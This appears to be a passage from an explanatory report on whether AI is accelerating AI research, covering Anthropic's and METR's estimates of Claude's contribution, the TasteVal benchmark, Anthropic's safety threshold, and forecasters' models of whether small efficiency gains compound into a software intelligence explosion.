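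The evidence for some acceleration on checkable tasks is fairly strong, and neither staff nor training compute explains it well. The claim that AI help caused most of the acceleration depends much more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Results from future models would help to distinguish the explanations. The trend should steepen further if AI help keeps growing faster than research gets harder, but stay at its new slope or flatten if a late change in training methods was the whole cause.

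### Claude's share of the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, so the figure would be too high if those models tended to exaggerate Claude's role. Such a bias would less easily explain the rise since February unless it had also grown.

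Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would not amount to a doubling of the pace. If it is a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time and go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Claude would also have to speed up the work that people lead. It probably does speed up that work, since it writes most of Anthropic's code.

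Leading research requires judgment about what to try next, and in mid-2026 Anthropic still described its acceleration as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Its essay from around the same time describes a direct test of that judgment, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen an unproductive direction. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice.

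Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%, but Anthropic had deliberately selected bad human decisions. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. Claude was thus becoming useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but that does not mean it was a better researcher than they were.

*TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, is a harder comparison. It gives people and AI systems eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants design the experiments and draw the conclusions, but the same coding agent runs everyone's experiments, so a model gets no credit for writing faster code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline, which is much stricter than an average.

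Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, matching the best human attempts with about 43% of the resources (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources*, 2026). The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Three doublings is an eightfold increase, so the best models at the start of that period probably needed more than three times as much compute as the best human attempts.

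This matters because chips for experiments are scarce, and a faster kernel is only one way to get more from them. If compute and researchers' work matter equally, as Cotra assumes, getting 2.3 times as much from every experiment would let researchers discover better methods about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's actual gain is probably smaller, because its researchers know their own projects well and already plan experiments with Claude's help.

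*TasteVal* is good evidence against the view that Claude can only tune code. But it covers only eight tasks, all chosen by someone else, and a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth studying. Scale is another limit. In April, Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but Anthropic found that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-sized models.

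### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold before the doubling has happened.

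For most of 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not observed a doubling. This was one of its two reasons for judging that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold; the other was that the model could not replace the company's researchers. On September 22, about six weeks before METR published its estimate, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling due to AI.

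Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then.

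The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But Anthropic publicly presented an estimate that could have fallen on either side of the threshold as a fairly definite "no". Anthropic has the same reason as Google to prefer that answer.

Anthropic changed its position as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first securities filing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's report, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It specified that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

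Anthropic therefore did not adopt METR's conclusion that AI had probably already caused most of a doubling. It officially forecasts that progress will reach or exceed that pace, with AI as a plausible cause. Investors may find this forecast attractive, but by making it the company also commits itself to treating the acceleration as a safety problem, so the forecast is harder to dismiss as marketing. Whether it comes true depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find and how much each one helps with the next.

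## How forecasters judge whether small savings compound

Forecasters were trying to estimate both quantities before AlphaEvolve launched. Much of their argument depends on a short series and one parameter.

### Two days of ordinary progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. That is about 0.49% a day (the natural logarithm of 6, divided by 365), so

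**1% ÷ 0.49% per day ≈ 2 days**

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time was therefore worth about as much to Google as two days of the field's normal progress.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a common capability scale and measured how much capability rises with training compute among models built by the same methods. They credited better methods with any improvement beyond what extra compute would produce. Only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data for this, and the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The comparison holds over most of that range, since a 1% saving would equal about five days of progress at twofold a year and about one day at fiftyfold.

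The sixfold figure would not include the faster kernel, because Ho and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in a training run, and AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic let the chips finish sooner without changing that number. For a developer, the two kinds of saving are worth about the same, since both free chips for other work.

Many savings worth only two days each can add up to a large gain. According to Genewein and colleagues, past gains in efficiency came largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. About 178 savings of 1% make training six times as efficient, so a developer that found one every two days would match the whole trend. The size of a single saving is therefore weak evidence about recursive self-improvement. Whether each saving makes the next ones arrive sooner matters more.

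### When one saving leads to another

Suppose that a saving of size *g* frees time or chips, and that researchers use them to find a further saving *q* times as large. That one leads to another, again *q* times as large as the last, and so on. If *q* is below 1, the total is

***g* + *gq* + *gq*² + … = *g*/(1 − *q*)**

With *g* = 1% and *q* = 0.5, the follow-on savings bring the total to 2% and then peter out. If *q* is 1 or more, the total has no limit:

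| *q* | Total after ten savings | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 16% | No limit |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 have completely different long-run outcomes, but they are still close after ten savings. AlphaEvolve's developers estimated that one round of feedback through Gemini takes months, so ten rounds would take years. For much of that time, outsiders with imprecise benchmark scores might not be able to tell which row applies.

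Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a fuller model around the same threshold. He replaces *q* with a "recursive reproduction number", which works much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease:

**reproduction number = χ*a*/σ**

Here, *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. Gains die out when the result is below 1 and compound when it is above 1.

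In Burtsev's model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress without changing this number, because the company reaches both the follow-on gains and the harder problems sooner. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that gains compound, and a company that has just crossed the threshold may seem to be progressing normally. By this reasoning, Google's steady capability index and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled can't show whether either company has crossed it.

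The time it takes to build a new model also limits how fast gains can compound. If the reproduction number is 1.4 and a development cycle takes six months (both figures are invented for illustration), an early gain can grow at most 1.4-fold every six months, however many researchers and chips the company adds.

Burtsev also shows that gains can compound across an industry even if they would die out within each company alone. For example, a 1% gain at either of two companies might lead to a further 0.7% at that company and 0.4% at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each company alone would be below the threshold for compounding, but together they would gain 1.1% for every 1%. A kernel tuned for Google's chips helps few other developers, but Google also published AlphaEvolve's search method, and outsiders have built their own versions.

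### The returns parameter

It is hard to trace how one saving leads to another, so forecasters usually estimate the returns parameter *r* from the history of a whole field. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units

***S* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>**

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates in proportion to *S*:

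**d*E*/d*t* = *S* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>**

The growth rate of *S* is *r* times the growth rate of *E*, which gives

**growth rate of *S* = *r* × (d*E*/d*t*)/*E* = *r* × *E*<sup>*r* − 1</sup>**

Because *E* keeps rising, the growth rate of *S* rises too if *r* is above 1, and progress is faster than exponential. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving but the growth rate falls. A lasting 1% increase in effort eventually makes software about *r*% more efficient, so *q* in the series of savings equals *r* when AI does all the research.

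The table shows how much the value of *r* matters if the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months:

| *r* | Second doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 3.6 | 2.4 months | 0.9 months |

When *r* is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. This is called hyperbolic growth. Nothing real can grow without limit, and Genewein and colleagues note that friction usually slows such growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve.

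AlphaEvolve is far from the fully automated case. If doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only 2<sup>*s*</sup>, with *s* below 1, progress accelerates only when *r* × *s* exceeds 1. If *r* is 1.2, *s* must be above 0.83.

A rough calculation shows how weak the feedback from the 1% cut probably was. Suppose that the training runs it sped up used a fifth of the computing power for developing Gemini, and that computing power and researchers' work matter equally (both assumptions are only illustrative). The cut then added 0.2% to the available computing power and 0.1% to research effort. With *r* at 1.2, the eventual follow-on gain is 0.12%, so *q* is 0.12 and the total is

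**1%/(1 − 0.12) ≈ 1.14%**

Together, the follow-on savings would equal about seven hours of ordinary progress. As AI takes over more of the research, *s* rises and the same 1% leads to more follow-on savings.

### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new ways to estimate *r* from past research. It estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled, and at somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Early analysis suggested a higher value for language models than for computer vision, but the data were weaker.

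Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, used such estimates to argue that full automation could produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates without additional chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this plausible. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modeled it in more detail, with values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 and a middle value of 1.2. The table of doubling times uses these same values, which cover outcomes from a near standstill to an explosion.

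The agreement between the two organizations is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both Forethought papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates.

Davidson and Houlden also needed a limit on how efficient software can become, since *r* must eventually fall as researchers approach it. They put the limit six to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the software that would exist when AI first automates the research. Effective compute, which combines better software with more and better chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching the limit would equal six to 16 years of progress at that rate. They conclude that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but is less likely to compress ten.

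Past data are a poor guide to sudden change. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studies often rely on average growth rates and assume steady progress, which makes it hard to account for sudden changes such as the arrival of reasoning models. The simple model also comes from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually. Full automation could expand the research workforce far beyond anything in those data, and discoveries do not increase in proportion to the number of researchers working in parallel.

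Forecasters also have trouble defining "twice as efficient." In the derivation, it means running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But better methods also make each researcher more capable, and forecasters have to guess how many extra researchers that gain is equivalent to. Counting this gain could raise *r* considerably. Some improvements, such as AlphaEvolve's kernel, reduce the compute needed to train a model but not to run it, so they don't directly increase the number of AI researchers.

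Diminishing returns alone do not settle whether small savings compound. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that harder research may be only a minor obstacle, but they limit this argument to the thinking part of research, not the experiments that AI researchers would still have to run.

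### Are chips for experiments a bottleneck?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company with a fixed number of chips can train only so many. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for a typical AI company that show how much this could matter. Its computing power grows about 3.7-fold a year, its research workforce 2.3-fold and its software efficiency threefold. In logarithms, these growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and people's work for one third, the return to both together is

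**1.1/(⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96**

In a software explosion, AI multiplies researchers but not chips, so only a third of the research input grows with software. The effective return falls to about 0.32, far below the threshold. Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates before co-founding the AI company Mechanize, gave a similar reason in 2025 for doubting an explosion. He argued that because computing power and algorithms have improved together, history does not show that researchers could have made the same progress without more chips.

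Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train twice as many experimental models of the same ability. If this applied fully to every experiment, both research inputs would grow with software and the return would rise back to 0.96. That is so close to 1 that a small error in any of the figures could change the forecast.

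An AI-discovered optimization such as a faster kernel speeds up any experiment that uses it, so it eases the shortage of chips even if it contributes no new research ideas. But a 1% faster kernel eases the shortage by at most 1%, and some experiments have to get larger as models grow.

The calculation above also assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips, and to the same degree at every scale. If researchers run out of useful work while they wait for experimental results, the supply of chips limits progress and extra AI researchers add almost nothing. Chips could also matter less than the calculation assumes, because better researchers may need fewer experiments. Claude's results on *TasteVal* are some evidence that they do.

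Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the probability that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50% in early 2025. He estimated that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year while research labor grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold and labor is responsible for nearly all of that, each doubling of labor doubles algorithmic efficiency about 2.7 times. If hardware is responsible for nearly all of it, more labor yields almost no improvement, and a probability near 50% is reasonable given how far apart these two cases are.

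Some methods also work better at larger scales, which makes past software progress harder to interpret. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small training runs and fourfold in very large ones. Someone who compared the old and new designs only at the larger scale would credit research with a fourfold gain, although most of it depended on more compute. In a software intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, that part of the gain would stop.

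Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, or 1.4-fold in three months, so the extra benefit of scale would distort each measurement only slightly. The argument is sound if he is right about how often companies measure progress.

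Recent evidence from Anthropic supports both sides of the dispute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. This suggests that companies can make rapid progress without ever-larger training runs, although a reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that "most" allows for the largest models having used more. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the view that experiments are the bottleneck.

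### What AlphaEvolve added to the forecasts

Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter *AI #116* described AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, as the exception to a calm before the next round of model releases. It was an important demonstration, but the 1% cut in Gemini's training time itself gave forecasters little reason to change their estimates. Their models already assumed that software would keep improving quickly, and any benefit to Gemini was part of that trend.

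*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published a month earlier, shows how much larger an effect a fast takeoff requires. In it, AI assistants make a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. A year at that pace would give the company an extra six months of progress, about 90 times the two days from AlphaEvolve's 1% cut. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Google reported only one saving in training time, and AI can help researchers in many other ways.

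A new *AI 2027* model, released in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model had. The main stated reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of it. Results like AlphaEvolve's belong to that period, so the revision is a more direct judgment of their importance than any comment about the 1% saving.

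That same month, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, still described faster progress through AI's help with research as a future possibility. They had also looked for accelerations in their capability scores. In the best fit, the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast from April 2024 onward as before, starting several months before the rise of reasoning models. A saving as small as AlphaEvolve's 1% could not have been visible in their trend.

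METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace is much closer to the kind of effect that *AI 2027* describes. The estimate gives anyone who dismissed feedback from AI research in 2025 because AlphaEvolve saved only 1% a reason to reconsider, even though METR limits it to well-specified tasks.

### Losses to friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to AI development but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he explained why he did not expect *AI 2027* to come true. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he sets three conditions for RSI: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each new model must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three from being met, and he argues that the more compute and agents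 companies add, "the more loss and repetition shows up".

Some results from the earlier cases fit this description. The agents in METR's speedrun test gained little from further spending, and the search systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied often deleted lines and later restored them.

However, human researchers also lose effort. They repeat each other's work, wait for meetings and follow bad ideas for months, yet the compute needed for a given capability has fallen quickly. Estimates of *r* from past research already include those losses, so Lambert's argument lowers the estimates only if AI systems lose more effort than people do. That is quite possible, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, but AI systems may also become less wasteful. In Prime Intellect's August test, the newer models already experimented more carefully than the older ones.

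Lambert also predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential". Whether other forecasters disagree with him depends on which scale he means. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores rise roughly in a straight line over time, and that each extra point requires multiplying training compute by the same factor, so a straight line on their scale is compatible with exponential growth in software efficiency. If Lambert means capability scores, he is predicting that the current trend will continue, which is what *r* = 1 would produce. If he means software efficiency, his forecast would be much more pessimistic, because *S* grows by the same amount each month in the fully automated model only when *r* = 0.5.

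His second condition is stricter than exponential growth requires. If every new model makes research more efficient by the same percentage, improvements can continue indefinitely without that percentage rising. Such improvements would support the feedback claim but not the acceleration claim.

### Research without a score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most tests of progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI) measure performance on tasks that are easy to verify. They take RSI seriously and expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they evaluated leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced.

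In Burtsev's terms, this chasm would lower χ, the share of gains that survives the whole development process. If AI can optimize kernels but not decide which research directions are promising, those decisions will take up a growing share of the remaining work. Because AlphaEvolve's successes have had narrow targets, the work outside them could limit an entire company's progress.

One reply is that AI companies need better models, not publishable papers, and can turn much of the work of improving them into measurable goals, such as lower training loss or a higher score on coding tasks. Another is that agents are also improving quickly at less structured work, such as choosing experiments in *TasteVal*.

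These replies only partly close the gap. *TasteVal* did not test the choice of research questions, and a good score on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with better models. If agents keep failing it while AI companies speed up, open-ended research is less of a bottleneck than Kapoor and colleagues believe. If the companies slow down as they run out of measurable problems, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right that open-ended research is the bottleneck.

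### Data that could narrow the range

Forecasters can't determine the value of *r* just by watching for faster progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but when the pace had not changed, it raised false alarms 38% of the time on average. Even a real acceleration could come from more chips or a single new training method.

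Direct experiments would be more informative. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to measure how much less they discover with fewer chips. It also suggests testing methods at several scales and separating the contribution of better training data from that of better algorithms. The first experiment would directly address the dispute over whether compute is a bottleneck. If researchers with half the chips made nearly as much progress, AI systems doing research could probably speed up discovery greatly without more hardware.

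Davidson asks AI companies to publish measurements of how their algorithmic gains vary with scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to release related data, publishing curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who welcomed OpenAI's data because compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

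Loss curves leave out gains from reinforcement learning and record only the results of research. To estimate *r*, forecasters also need to know how much work people and AI agents put into each improvement and how many chips they used.
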